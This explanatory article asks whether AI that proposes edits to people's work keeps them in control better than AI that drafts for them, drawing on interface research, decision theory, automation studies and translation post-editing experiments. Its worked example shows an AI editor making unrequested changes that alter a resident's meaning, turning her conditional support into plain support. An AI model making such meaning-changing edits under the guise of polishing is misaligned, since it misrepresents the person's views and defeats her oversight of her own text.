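# Does AI that edits human work keep people in control better than AI that generates it?

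## What is editing-centred AI, and what does being in control mean?

Editing-centred AI is software that proposes changes to work a person has already made, such as a letter, a translation or a computer program. Used generatively, the same technology produces finished work from an instruction. Whether editing leaves the person in control, as its supporters usually argue, depends on how the person and the software divide the work and on what "control" means.

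Suppose a resident wants to tell her city council what she thinks of a planned bus lane. Without AI, she would write: "I think the bus lane on Mill Road is probably a good idea. But the shops lose there parking, and I would want to see a plan for deliveries before it opens." AI can be involved in four ways.

In human-first editing, she writes those two sentences and the AI proposes changes. It might correct "there" to "their", delete "probably", and turn "would want to see" into "look forward to seeing". She decides what the letter argues and then accepts, rejects or adapts each change.

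An inline suggestion arrives while the writer is still composing. She types "I think the bus lane on Mill Road is" and the words "a welcome step for the whole city" appear at the cursor. She can accept the phrase or keep typing, and she may face that choice in every sentence, often before she has finished the thought. *Who Owns the Text?* (Zhang, Bu and Dhillon, 2026) describes a text editor with inline suggestions. The writer presses a button to request a suggestion, which appears in light grey. Pressing Tab accepts it up to the next punctuation mark, and the accepted words turn black like the rest of the draft.

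In AI-first drafting, a person gives the AI a request, such as "write to the council about the bus lane, in favour but worried about deliveries", and then revises the paragraph it writes. They decide what to ask for and what to keep, cut or correct, but the draft's order, emphasis and reasons come from the AI.

In autonomous generation, she tells an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks, to answer the council's consultation for her. The agent finds the form, writes the comment and submits it. She decides what instruction to give but makes no other decisions before the comment is submitted.

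### Three variables behind one contrast

The common contrast between "editing" and "generating" mixes three differences: who writes first, how large a piece the person judges at once, and whether the AI shows its changes one by one or returns a rewritten whole.

Who writes first is partly a matter of degree. Gero, Long and colleagues (2026), in *From Planning to Revision*, divide AI help into planning, drafting and revising. In one of their arrangements, the AI wrote a draft from the participant's own outline, so it produced the first version of the text from ideas the person had already set out. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, varied how much of the writer's own input the AI received. Writers rated their agreement with a political proposition from 0 to 100, listed their reasons, and wrote a full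 paragraph. The AI received only one of these and produced a new paragraph, which the writer could edit. Even writers whose full paragraph went into the model ended up correcting the AI's text.

As that last step shows, two opposite arrangements are easily confused. In "AI edits human", the person writes a draft and the AI proposes changes for the person to approve. In "human edits AI", the AI writes the draft and the person has to find what is wrong with it. People use "AI-assisted writing" for both. *Suggestion Lists vs. Continuous Generation* (2022), a paper on writing with phones, says that when the software keeps generating text, the AI is the writer and the user acts as an editor, whereas a user who picks from a list of suggested phrases is still directing the writing.

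In translation, "post-editing" means correcting a finished machine translation, so it is a form of AI-first drafting despite its name. Cheng, Smith-Renner and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping the Design Space of Human-AI Interaction in Text Summarization*, sorted the arrangements in 70 papers into five types: guiding the model's output, selecting or rating it, post-editing, interactive editing (the model updates its text after each correction), and writing with model assistance. The model starts the work in both types with "editing" in the name, and the person starts it only when guiding the model or writing with its assistance. A claim that editing keeps people in control can therefore refer to people editing an AI's work or to an AI editing theirs.

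The size of the piece matters separately. The resident might rule on a word, a sentence or the whole letter. Arnold and Kim (2025), in *Interaction-Required Suggestions for Control, Ownership, and Awareness in Human-AI Co-Writing*, propose a measure that bears on this, the amplification ratio:

amplification ratio = entropy of the system's output ÷ entropy of the user's input

Entropy is the amount of information in a message, counted in bits, and it is lower when the message is more predictable. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. If someone accepts 95 of every 100 suggestions, each answer is predictable enough to carry only about 0.3 bits. An essay generated from a one-line prompt has a high ratio. A grammar correction that needs a single click does too, as Arnold and Kim point out, although most people would call the correction editing. On this measure, a resident who clicks "accept"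 down a list of changes to her own letter may contribute less to the revision than a neighbour who writes a long, exact brief contributes to an AI draft. The ratio does not capture how carefully someone thought before clicking, and its inventors present it as measurable in principle.

An interface can present the same AI revision in different ways. *PeerPen* (Kim, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for people who reply to posts in online mental health communities. A "Generate" button drafts a reply, and an "Improve" button revises the text already in the box, which may be the person's own. To improve a draft, a model first writes a complete revised reply. A second pass then compares it with the draft and splits the difference into separate replacements and insertions. The old words appear struck through in red beside the new ones in green, and the person can apply or ignore each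 change. Without the second pass, the person would see the same revision as one finished block.

### What the model produces and what a diff shows

PeerPen needs two steps because of how a large language model writes. Such a model is a program that its developers have trained on a very large body of text to estimate which word, or fragment of a word, is likely to come next. It adds one fragment, takes the longer text as its new starting point, and repeats. The probability it gives to a whole passage is the product of these steps:

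P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The standard method is to write text from left to right, though some newer models fill it in out of order. Usually the software makes every choice along the way and the person sees only the result. Arnold and Kim sketch an interface that lets the person make these choices. They imagine a Wikipedia editor revising the introduction to an article about a book. Once she has the title and the author, buttons offer "revolutionized", "presents" and "is" as the next word, and she taps one or types her own. The person makes more of the decisions, even though the underlying model is an ordinary one.

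When someone asks a model to correct a paragraph, it commonly writes out the whole paragraph again, copying most of it, so it can also change words that needed no correction. Some tools instead instruct the model to return only a list of replacements, which confines the changes to the places on the list.

When the model returns a full new version, other software has to work out what changed. It produces a diff, a programming term for a list of the deletions and insertions that turn the old text into the new one. A common method looks for the longest sequence of words, or lines of code, that both versions contain in the same order, and marks everything else as removed or added. Tracked changes in a word processor are the same kind of record, with a button to accept or reject each change.

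The diff for the resident's letter has three short entries: "there" becomes "their", "probably" disappears, and "would want to see" becomes "look forward to seeing". They look similar on screen, but the first corrects a spelling mistake, the second removes a doubt, and the third softens a condition into a pleasantry. A diff shows where the wording changed, and the reader still has to judge whether the meaning changed too. It also becomes less useful as the rewriting gets heavier, because a thoroughly rewritten paragraph is red and green almost throughout.

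### Four meanings of control

Researchers have often left "control" vague. *How does HCI Understand Human Autonomy and Agency?* (2023), a review of work on human-computer interaction, found an explicit definition of autonomy or agency in only about a third of the papers it covered. The review separates the material side of control, what a person can do or decide, from the experience of being in control, and notes that the two may not match. Felt control and psychological ownership are experiences, oversight concerns what the person can actually do, and intent preservation is a property of the result.

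Felt control is the control people report having over the work. *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (Reza, Thomas-Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) describes a writer's sense of agency as perceived control and autonomy over the writing process, and links ownership to the final text. The standard way to measure felt control is a rating-scale questionnaire that people complete after the task.

Psychologists also try to measure the sense of agency before people reflect on it. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, distinguish the judgement of agency, which a person reaches afterwards by thinking about who caused what, from the feeling of agency, which accompanies an action without conscious thought. Researchers usually measure the feeling through intentional binding, the tendency to perceive a deliberate action and its outcome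 as closer together in time than they were. For example, a participant presses a key, hears a sound after a short gap and estimates how long the gap lasted. An underestimate counts as a sign of agency. According to the 2023 review, the link between this measure and conscious experience remains unclear. The method also suits events a moment apart, so a questionnaire is more practical for studying an afternoon's work on a report.

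Psychological ownership is the feeling that a piece of work is one's own, whatever its legal status. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (Joshi and Vogel, 2025) measures it with four questions, about personal ownership, responsibility, personal connection and emotional connection, and averages the answers on a scale from 0 to 100. Zhang and colleagues use the same four topics on a seven-point scale. The average can hide a difference that matters at work, because someone may feel fully responsible for a tax letter but have no emotional connection to it. Zhang and colleagues also ask how responsible people feel "for the text you wrote", which assumes that they wrote it, although that is part of what a study of authorship is trying to find out.

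Intent preservation is how far the final result says or does what the person meant. The simplest way to measure it is to ask the person. Kim and colleagues had people rate whether a revised reply kept the core content of their original, and whether it kept their tone and style. This relies on the writer having noticed any change. Röttger and colleagues instead had readers rate both the writer's own paragraph and an AI paragraph that the writer had edited, without knowing which texts involved AI. The readers rated 29 points, including how extreme the writer's opinion seemed, and a consistent difference between the two versions counts as a distortion. The weakness of using the writer's own words as the standard is that a clumsy writer may also misstate what she thinks, so an AI version that departs from them could be closer to her view.

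Computed comparisons avoid the cost of recruiting readers. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, use several. One turns each essay into an embedding, a long list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning near each other, and records how far and in which direction an edit moves it. Another compares how often each word occurs before and after, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the two sets of word frequencies and M is their average, then

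JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

This measure is 0 when the word frequencies are identical and 1 when the texts have no words in common. They also have a second language model label essays as for, against or neutral on the question. Each method can be wrong. Adding "not" reverses a sentence's meaning but barely changes the word counts, while a shift in tone can move an embedding even if the claim stays the same. Any revision changes a text somewhat, so Abdulhai and colleagues compare the AI's edits of 86 student essays with the students' own revisions of the same drafts, made in response to the same expert feedback. Such comparisons can reveal semantic drift, a change in meaning introduced by edits meant only to improve the wording.

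Oversight is the person's actual ability to notice, understand and reverse what the AI did. Researchers can test noticing by planting mistakes or unrequested changes in the AI's output, then counting how many the person catches and how many sound passages they wrongly flag. They can test understanding by asking the person to explain the document's argument, or what a piece of the program does, without help from the AI. Reversal needs a separate test, because someone may notice and understand a change only after an agent has submitted a letter containing it. Measuring how much people edit is a poor substitute for these tests, because a writer who leaves the AI's paragraph alone may have checked and approved it, or may never have read it closely.

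A person can have some of the four without the others, even in a two-sentence letter. Suppose the resident glances at the three changes and accepts them all. Her letter now reads: "I think the bus lane on Mill Road is a good idea. But the shops lose their parking, and I look forward to seeing a plan for deliveries before it opens." She wrote first, the tool listed every change and she approved each one, so on a questionnaire she might well report full control and ownership. But the official who sorts the replies counts her as a supporter and misses her condition. She could have rejected the two changes that caused this, but she did not notice their effect. Her neighbour starts from an AI draft, deletes two reasons he does not hold, puts his own condition back in, and sends a letter that matches his views exactly, though he may still feel that someone else wrote it.

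## Why might proposing edits keep people in control?

The theoretical case for editing comes from research on mixed-initiative interfaces, in which a person and a machine can each start an action on shared work. A person who acts first gives the software evidence of what she wants. If the software then suggests a small change that she can see and refuse, a wrong guess does little harm. She gets much of the help that automation offers and still makes the decisions. Researchers developed this argument in the 1990s for film databases, web browsers and calendars, well before language models could revise text.

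### Direct manipulation and software agents

Shneiderman and Maes (1997), in *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*, debated whether people should operate software themselves or hand tasks to it. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, had coined "direct manipulation" in 1982 for interfaces that let people point at what they want to change, see the result at once and reverse it. One of his examples, FilmFinder, plotted 1,500 films by year and popularity, and updated the display within a tenth of a second as the user dragged a slider to exclude long films. Shneiderman argued that users could take responsibility for the outcome because they could see what each action did, and he called responsibility the central issue of the debate.

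Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Lab, built software agents, by which she meant programs that learn users' habits and act for them while the users do other things. One of them, Kasbah, traded second-hand goods. An owner could tell it to ask $12 for a CD, accept no less than $9 and hold out for most of two months, and it would do the haggling. Maes argued that people with too much to do delegate, that the web was too large and disordered to control with sliders, and that most of its new users had no training. She said that even with a perfect interface for repairing her car's engine, she would still want someone else to repair it. She granted that she would then never learn about cars, but said she would rather learn about other things.

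The example of the mechanic is a good argument for delegation when the customer can judge the result without understanding the work, as a driver can by driving the car. Maes also chose tasks in which mistakes do little harm, such as recommending web pages, where a dull suggestion wastes a few seconds. A letter to the council doesn't meet either condition very well. The resident has to read it closely to tell whether it says what she thinks, and a mistake is hard to take back once she has sent it.

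By the end of their debate, Shneiderman and Maes held similar views. Shneiderman conceded "half a point" by accepting that adaptive algorithms could be useful underneath an interface that stayed predictable. Maes insisted that agents complement direct manipulation, and imagined a FilmFinder in which an agent highlighted films the user might like while the user kept the sliders. Human-first editing has much the same design, since the person writes the draft and the AI proposes changes to it.

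Both of them, however, switched between having control and feeling in control without distinguishing the two. Maes said that users "must never feel out of control". Shneiderman said that his displays gave users the feeling of being in control, and that they could therefore be responsible for their decisions. That inference needs an argument, as a mishap at one of the debates showed. A colleague, Alan Wexelblat, photographed the event with Shneiderman's autofocus camera, which Maes had suggested was a sort of agent. Wexelblat pointed the camera and pressed the button for every picture, but the camera focused on whatever was at the centre of the frame, usually a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman later found that almost all the slides were unusable. He divided the blame between himself, Wexelblat and perhaps a manufacturer whose design gave the user too little feedback.

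### Automation and control on separate scales

Engineers had long assumed that more automation meant less human control. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank's ten levels of automation, published in 1978, form a single scale from full human control to full automation, as do the standard levels for self-driving cars. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, put automation and human control on separate axes, so that a product can be high on both. An airbag has high automation and low human control, because it must inflate before anyone could approve it. Playing the piano involves low automation and high human control, and a mousetrap is low on both.

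Shneiderman's most useful example is a pump for pain relief after surgery. A plain drip delivers a fixed amount. A more automated pump sets the dose from sensors, but these do not measure how much pain the patient feels. A pump with a trigger lets the patient ask for more, and a lockout of six to ten minutes between doses guards against an overdose. Shneiderman's preferred design keeps the trigger and adds software that works out a suitable dose for that patient and explains the limits. The trigger conveys something only the patient knows. In human-first editing, the draft similarly conveys what the writer means before the software changes anything.

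Shneiderman also gives the phone camera as an example of high automation with high control. It sets focus and exposure automatically, but it shows the picture before the user takes it, and she can tap the screen if it has focused on the wrong thing. Wexelblat's camera automated the same task without showing him the result. Under Shneiderman's design principles, which generalise this difference, designers should keep the objects of interest visible, make actions small and reversible, and report what the system has done. He cites spell checking as a task that designers have automated while preserving the user's control.

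Shneiderman's framework does not favour editing over generation as such. Someone who gives an AI an exact brief, inspects its draft and can reverse any part of it also combines high automation with high control. Shneiderman also lists objective measures of control and autonomy as future work. Until they exist, a designer can claim that a product offers both high automation and high control without measuring either.

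### A representation that both sides can edit

In *Agency plus Automation* (2019), Jeffrey Heer, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, proposed building such tools around "shared representations", which are descriptions of a task that the person and the software can each produce and act on. His cases are cleaning data, exploring data through charts, and translation.

The data-cleaning tool Wrangler shows how this works. Suppose a spreadsheet column holds entries such as "Leeds, 2019", and an analyst wants the years. Without help, she would write a short program, test it on a few rows and inspect the output. In Wrangler, she highlights "2019" in one cell. The software predicts which operations she might intend, such as "extract the digits after the comma" or "extract the last four characters", and previews what each would do to the table. She picks one, adjusts it or rejects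 them all. Each operation is a line in a small, purpose-built programming language, so she could have written it herself, and she can reuse it on new data. Heer's lecture slides, *Agency + Automation*, summarize the sequence as guide, predict and decide. The person guides and decides, while the software predicts.

Wrangler's users welcomed suggestions that followed something they had just done, but they often ignored unprompted ones and preferred to keep the initiative. This slightly favours human-first editing over help that appears while the person is still thinking. Voyager, Heer's tool for exploring data, recommends charts related to the one on screen. Its users saw more than four times as many combinations of variables as they did with existing tools, and worked with more than twice as many. One user was uneasy about this, saying "it's also spoiling that I start thinking less".

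In prose, the shared representation is the text itself, so a writer can change an AI's edit as easily as her own words. But a Wrangler operation is exact, and the preview shows its whole effect on the table. A writer reading a diff still has to work out what the edit does to the meaning.

### When should the software act?

Even a well-designed proposal takes up attention, and some proposals are wrong. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, worked out when software should act on an uncertain estimate of what someone wants. He had built LookOut, a scheduling assistant for the Outlook email program. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated from its text how likely she was to want to check her calendar or arrange a meeting. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked whether she wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled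 in an appointment for her to correct. If it could not find a definite date, it showed the most likely week.

Several of Horvitz's twelve principles would serve as a specification for an editing tool. The software should limit the harm from a poor guess, and users should be able to call it up or dismiss it easily and refine what it produces. When the software is unsure, it should do less and do it correctly.

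The rule for acting comes from decision theory. Let G mean that the person wants the action, and let p be the probability of G given what the software can observe. Write A for acting and ¬A for holding back. There are four possible outcomes, and each has a utility, u, between 0 and 1. The expected utility of each choice is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

expected utility of acting = p × u(A,G) + (1 − p) × u(A,¬G)

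expected utility of holding back = p × u(¬A,G) + (1 − p) × u(¬A,¬G)

The software should act when the first is larger. The threshold p* is the probability at which they are equal. Setting one equal to the other and collecting terms gives

p* × [u(A,G) − u(¬A,G)] = (1 − p*) × [u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)]

The bracket on the left is the benefit, b, of acting when the person wants it. The bracket on the right is the cost, c, of acting when she does not. Solving for the threshold:

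p* = c ÷ (b + c)

The rule adapts sensibly to the user's situation. If she is deep in another task, an unwanted interruption is more disruptive, so c rises and the software needs a higher level of confidence before it acts. If she is in a hurry, going without help she wants sets her back more, so b rises and the threshold falls.

Suppose a tool is considering a change to the resident's letter. In this invented example, making a change she wants has a utility of 1, and so does leaving alone a sentence she wants left alone. Failing to make a wanted change has a utility of 0.4, because the letter still works without it. Making an unwanted change has a utility of 0, because it misstates her view. The benefit b of making a wanted change is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, the harm c of making an unwanted one is 1 − 0 = 1, and p* is 1 ÷ 1.6 = 0.625. The tool should make the change only if there is at least a 62.5%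 chance that she wants it.

Now suppose she sees every unwanted change and can undo it with a click, losing only 0.2 in utility to time and annoyance. An unwanted change then has a utility of 0.8, and p* falls to 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25, so the tool can reasonably offer changes that she will probably reject. This supports the case for editing, because when changes are easy to undo, it is worthwhile for software to offer help on weak evidence.

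But she can undo only the changes she notices. If she catches a quarter of the unwanted changes and the rest stay in the letter, the average utility of an unwanted change is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.2. The loss is then 0.8, which raises p* to 0.8 ÷ 1.4, or about 0.57.

| What happens to unwanted changes | Average utility | Threshold p* |
|---|---|---|
| All stay in the letter | 0 | 0.625 |
| The writer notices and undoes all of them | 0.8 | 0.25 |
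| The writer notices and undoes one in four | 0.2 | about 0.57 |

The undo button is the same in the last two rows, but it loses most of its value in the last one. A designer who assumes perfect detection will also set the tool wrongly. If a change has a 30% chance of being wanted and the writer catches every unwanted change, making it has an expected utility of 0.86, against 0.82 for holding back. If she catches only a quarter of unwanted changes, the expected utility of making it drops to 0.44, and the tool does considerable harm by acting.

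An obvious way for an AI to avoid making unwanted changes is to ask first, which Horvitz's framework allows for and which a tracked change does by waiting for approval. Suppose that asking has a utility of 0.9 whether or not the writer wants the change, since reading the question takes her a moment either way, and that a change made without asking is permanent. Asking is then the best choice when the probability that she wants the change is between about 0.17 and 0.9. But if she approves an unwanted change because she doesn't see what is wrong with it, the result is the same as if the AI hadn't asked. If she does this with three out of four unwanted changes, asking about an unwanted change has an average utility of only 0.225, and asking is the best choice only when the probability is between about 0.61 and 0.69.

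So the case for editing depends on people noticing bad edits. The interface can help them do that but can't guarantee it, and neither can expertise. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (2025) gives the example of a programmer who accepts AI-written code with a security hole even though she has the expertise to act differently. Horvitz's algebra doesn't settle how often people catch unwanted changes, which has to be measured. It also assumes that the person's goal is settled before the software acts, which fits a meeting request better than an opinion they are still forming.

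### Can people check work they no longer do?

The main theoretical objection is older than the debate between Shneiderman and Maes. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about the people who oversee automated industrial plants and aircraft. She observed that designers automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable, and then rely on that operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

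Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced plant operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting, but after a long period of only monitoring, they may overshoot and correct like a beginner, possibly during an emergency. Taking over also requires knowing what the plant is doing. Operators who ran a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who has to intervene suddenly can't prepare this way.

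Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if the computer makes better decisions than the operator could, the operator has no sound basis for overruling it. Automation therefore leaves people with "a task which is only possible for someone who is in on-line control", meaning someone running the process directly.

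Much of this also applies to a person who approves an AI's edits. Clicking "accept" down a list is similar to filling in the log. Better models may make the checking harder, because people are bad at watching for rare events, such as a bad edit among hundreds of good ones. Bainbridge also worried that the first automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. People who learned to write before AI could do it may be like those former operators. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) similarly argues that collaboration tools multiply human ability only if the user supplies the expertise, just as a stethoscope doesn't help a layperson. Shneiderman, who cites Bainbridge, lists the loss of skills and vigilance among the difficult questions that his framework leaves open.

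Defenders of editing can reasonably reply that the person still does the writing. Bainbridge suggested preserving operators' skill by letting them run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, and a writer who drafts every letter herself gets much more practice than that. She also knows what she meant when she checks the AI's edits. The resident wrote "probably" because she had doubts, and she can remember having them. Her neighbour, correcting an AI's draft, has to work out his view of each sentence as he reads it. Unlike operators facing a failing reactor, both can usually leave a letter for an hour, and Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure.

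The reply is stronger as an argument against AI-first drafting and autonomous generation than as a defence of every editing tool. Bainbridge noted that operators running a plant by hand notice odd behaviour in the variables they are using, but may be no better than anyone else at noticing changes in the others. Similarly, a writer checking a list of spelling corrections is attending to spelling, and may miss an edit that softens a condition. Practice also preserves only the skills that a person still uses. If a writer drafts and the AI always revises, she loses practice in cutting, reordering and choosing between near-synonyms, which she needs in order to judge a revision. Accepting advice does not replace that practice, since on Bainbridge's account an operator who follows advice gets no practice in thinking the problem through. Maes could forget about engines because her mechanic did not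 need her to inspect the repair, but a writer using an editing tool does need to inspect the edits.

Research on medical records suggests that both sides are partly right. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021) tested experts who found clinical concepts, such as procedures, in doctors' notes and matched them to standard labels. The software either recommended labels or filled in annotations in advance. The experts corrected the model's errors, as defenders of editing would hope. But they also took less initiative, and the reply to Bainbridge depends on people continuing to do their share of the work.

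## What did research on translators find?

Professional translators were correcting machine output, a task called post-editing, long before language models could draft documents, and researchers have logged their work keystroke by keystroke. In 1960 Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early machine translation researcher who was pessimistic about fully automatic systems, called for a "machine-post-editor partnership". He wrote that its decisive problem was finding "the region of optimality in the continuum of possible divisions of labor". *Human Effort and Machine Learnability in Computer Aided Translation* (Green, Wang and colleagues, 2014) quotes him at the start of its comparison of post-editing with interactive translation, in which the machine keeps updating its proposal to fit what the translator types.

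The machine writes the first version in both cases, so neither is an example of AI editing human work. The comparison is still useful because the task stays the same while the translator's influence over the text varies.

### Correcting a translation and steering one

In post-editing, software splits the text into segments, usually single sentences, and translates each one. The translator then compares each segment with the source and corrects the errors. Green, Heer and Manning show one such correction in *The Efficacy of Human Post-Editing for Language Translation*. The English sentence, about schizophrenia, begins "The latter may range from loss of train of thought". The machine's French version began "Celui-ci peut aller de la perte d'un train de la pensée", which has a singular subject and translates "train" as a railway train. The translator made the subject and verb plural, changed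 "d'un train" to "du fil" (the thread), and left the other words alone, so the finished sentence keeps the machine's structure and most of its vocabulary.

Green and colleagues built an interactive tool that shows the machine's translation in grey. A menu at the cursor offers up to four ways to continue, each a natural unit such as a noun phrase. The translator can choose one or type something else, and the grey text updates to match. A single key accepts all the grey text, and a translator who presses it immediately is simply post-editing. In Jeffrey Heer's terms, the unfinished translation is a shared representation because both the translator and the machine can add to it.

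### Prefix decoding

Interactive translation needs a machine that can continue a sentence it would not have started. The technique that makes this possible is prefix decoding. Call the source sentence f and a candidate translation e. The system describes each candidate with a list of numbers, φ(e, f), which record such things as how often its phrases have translated the phrases in f before and how natural it sounds. It multiplies each number by a weight from another list, w, and adds up the results to get the candidate's score. Ordinary machine translation picks the candidate with the highest score:

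ê = arg max over all e of w · φ(e, f)

Now let h, the prefix, be the text that the translator has typed or accepted so far. Prefix decoding adds one condition:

ê = arg max over all e that begin with h of w · φ(e, f)

One medical sentence in the experiment, about a cancer drug, was "tarceva parvient ainsi à stopper la croissance", which a translator translated as "tarceva was thus able to halt the growth". Suppose the system had four candidates, including this one. The other three and the scores are invented.

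| Candidate | Score | Prefix: "Tarceva was" | Prefix: "Tarceva was thus able to halt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarceva thus manages to stop the growth | 8.1 | no match | no match |
| Tarceva thus succeeds in stopping growth | 7.4 | no match | no match |
| Tarceva was thus able to stop the growth | 6.8 | best match | no match |
| Tarceva was thus able to halt the growth | 6.5 | match | best match |

Before the translator types anything, the system shows the first candidate. She prefers the past tense and types "Tarceva was". This rules out the two highest-scoring candidates, and the grey text changes to "thus able to stop the growth". She accepts "thus able to" but types "halt" instead of "stop". Only the last candidate still fits, so the system suggests "the growth", which she accepts. She has typed three of the eight words.

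A misspelling or an unfamiliar drug name would leave the system with no matching candidate, so Green and colleagues had it add temporary rules that allow any source word to produce the unknown word. These rules score so low that the system uses them only as a last resort. The system also has to repeat the search whenever the translator changes the text, and users found it sluggish unless it responded within about 300 milliseconds. A language model that writes from left to right can do much the same thing by continuing from the translator's words.

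Prefix decoding, unlike most human-first editing, protects the translator's words. If the translator changes "stop" to "halt", the machine cannot change it back, whereas a model that revises a finished draft can change any word in it. But prefix decoding does not protect the text after the cursor, so each keystroke can change all of it, including a phrase that the translator had just read and was happy with.

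### Fewer keystrokes, slower work

TransType, a project that began in the 1990s, first tested the idea. *Human-centered, augmented machine translation* (Briva-Iglesias, 2025) reports that simulations suggested translators could save up to 66% of their keystrokes. When people used the system, their productivity fell by up to 35% compared with typing unaided, yet they believed they were working faster. *Evaluating the Effects of Interactivity in a Post-Editing Workbench* (Underwood, Mesa-Lao and colleagues) reports a 17% loss in one TransType evaluation, whose participants expected to gain from the system after proper training. The tests were small, and one involved four professionals and six students for 20 minutes.

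A count of saved keystrokes leaves out the time a person spends reading proposals. A translator who already knows the next word may type it faster than she can read the machine's suggestion and decide whether to take it. A successor project, TransType2, had better results. Over ten days, six professionals worked 12.5% to 20% faster with its help than without it. The project did not compare interactive translation with post-editing, so it could not show which kind of help was better.

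In 2009, Philipp Koehn had ten students translate between English and French in five ways: unaided, by post-editing, and with three kinds of interactive help. They worked at their own pace over two weeks. On average, they translated faster and better with each of the four kinds of help than with none. According to Briva-Iglesias, post-editing was 39% faster than interactive translation, but the students rated the interactive mode more highly. Some of the students were not native speakers of the languages they were working with, so their speeds may be a poor guide to how fast professionals work.

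### How far a machine's draft shapes the result

In 2013 Green and colleagues compared post-editing with unaided translation more carefully. They hired 16 translators for each of three languages, Arabic, French and German, and gave them 27 sentences from English Wikipedia articles. Each translator translated some sentences from scratch and post-edited Google Translate's version of the others. Online workers then compared the translations in pairs. Post-editing was faster in all three languages, and the workers ranked the post-edited translations higher, which surprised the researchers.

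Post-editing also changed how people worked. Unaided translators read the sentence, typed a draft and then revised it, in phases visible in the logs. Post-editors typed and clicked less, and spent more of their time in longer pauses. The researchers called post-editing a more passive activity, although post-editors could equally have been reading closely during the pauses.

To test whether the machine's draft had influenced the translators, the researchers calculated an edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into another. In every language, the post-edited translations were closer to Google's version than the unaided translations of the same sentences were. Translators still changed the draft, often arriving at a version that neither they nor the machine would have produced alone. Raters preferred the post-edited translations, so they detected no harm from the machine's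 influence. But when a sentence has several good translations, the one a post-editor ends up with depends partly on the machine's draft.

The translators' opinions were less reliable than the logs. One translator, who didn't know that the researchers' machine translations came from Google, told them the translations were far better than Google's.

### Better quality at a lower speed

The 2014 experiment compared the interactive tool with plain post-editing. Green and colleagues recruited 16 professionals to translate from French into English and another 16 to translate from English into German. Each translated about 3,000 words of software menus, medical text and news, slightly more than a normal day's work, and did part of it in each mode. Translators from French took about 46.0 seconds a sentence when post-editing and 54.6 seconds in the interactive mode, which was 19% slower. Translators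 into German took 51.8 seconds when post-editing and 63.3 seconds in the interactive mode, which was 22% slower. However, all the translators already knew post-editing, and none had used the interactive mode before.

Six professional raters ranked the translations. From French into English, where the researchers considered the machine strong, the interactive translations did better. After allowing for differences between translators and sentences, an interactive translation had an estimated chance of about 53% of winning a comparison, compared with 47% for a post-edited one. The researchers described this as the first time an interactive interface had improved on post-editing. In German, where the machine was weaker, they found no significant difference.

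The researchers also measured how far the final text differed from the machine's original version, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 100 (a complete rewrite). For French to English, the score was 23.5 after post-editing and 24.1 after interactive work. For English to German, it was 37.2 and 39.6. Translators moved slightly further from the first version when they could steer the machine, though this may be partly because they accepted its later proposals. Heavy editing was associated with lower quality in French to English but higher quality in English to German, as one would expect if good output needs little correction and bad output needs a lot.

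Corrections can also give translators some influence over future proposals. After the experiment, Green and colleagues adjusted the system's weights to fit what the translators had written. The original system had rendered part of a French phrase about chemotherapy as "previous chemotherapy line". The adjusted one produced "one line of chemotherapy before", the exact wording two of the translators had used. The translators had this influence as a group. The system learned from several of them at once, so it could give one translator a colleague's wording.

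### Text that nobody checked

In June 2013, the European project CASMACAT compared post-editing with interactive translation in a professional setting. Nine freelancers for a Madrid translation company, with an average of 23 years' experience, translated English news into Spanish using plain post-editing, a basic interactive mode and an advanced interactive mode with options such as colouring words that had low confidence scores. *Interactive Translation Prediction vs. Conventional Post-editing in Practice* (Sanchis-Trilles, Alabau and colleagues, 2014) reports that, excluding pauses of 200 seconds or more, translators averaged 73.0 seconds a segment with post-editing, 77.0 with the basic interactive mode and 92.4 with the advanced one. The basic mode needed about 6% fewer insertions and deletions than post-editing. Reviewers later changed about a tenth of the words, whichever mode the translator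 had used.

Overall quality was similar, but translators introduced more errors in the basic interactive mode than in post-editing. Underwood and colleagues had someone score each segment for these errors, and found 0.23 per segment in the interactive mode and 0.15 after post-editing, or roughly one extra error in every 12 segments. Eye-tracking showed that this happened because translators often looked away after typing a correction, without checking whether the software had filled in more text. The workbench treats everything to the left of the cursor as approved, but text to the right can end up in the translation without anyone having read it.

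Translators also looked at the source text less in the basic interactive mode, where it received 26% of their gaze fixations, against about 33% during post-editing. The changing proposals drew their eyes to the translation, while the source text they needed to spot mistakes was in the other window. With only nine translators, the difference in errors could be due to chance, but this shift in gaze is a plausible cause. The advanced mode produced 0.14 new errors per segment, so its extra information may have helped people check, but it was the slowest of the three modes.

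These experienced translators had mixed reactions to the interactive mode. After using the basic version, six or seven of the nine (the two papers on the trial give different counts) said they would have preferred to work without it, but only two said so after using the advanced version. Some touch typists ignored the proposals, and the logs show people typing over a proposed word with the same word. Others improved with practice. By the last set of texts, one translator produced 1,620 words an hour in the advanced mode and 1,058 when post-editing.

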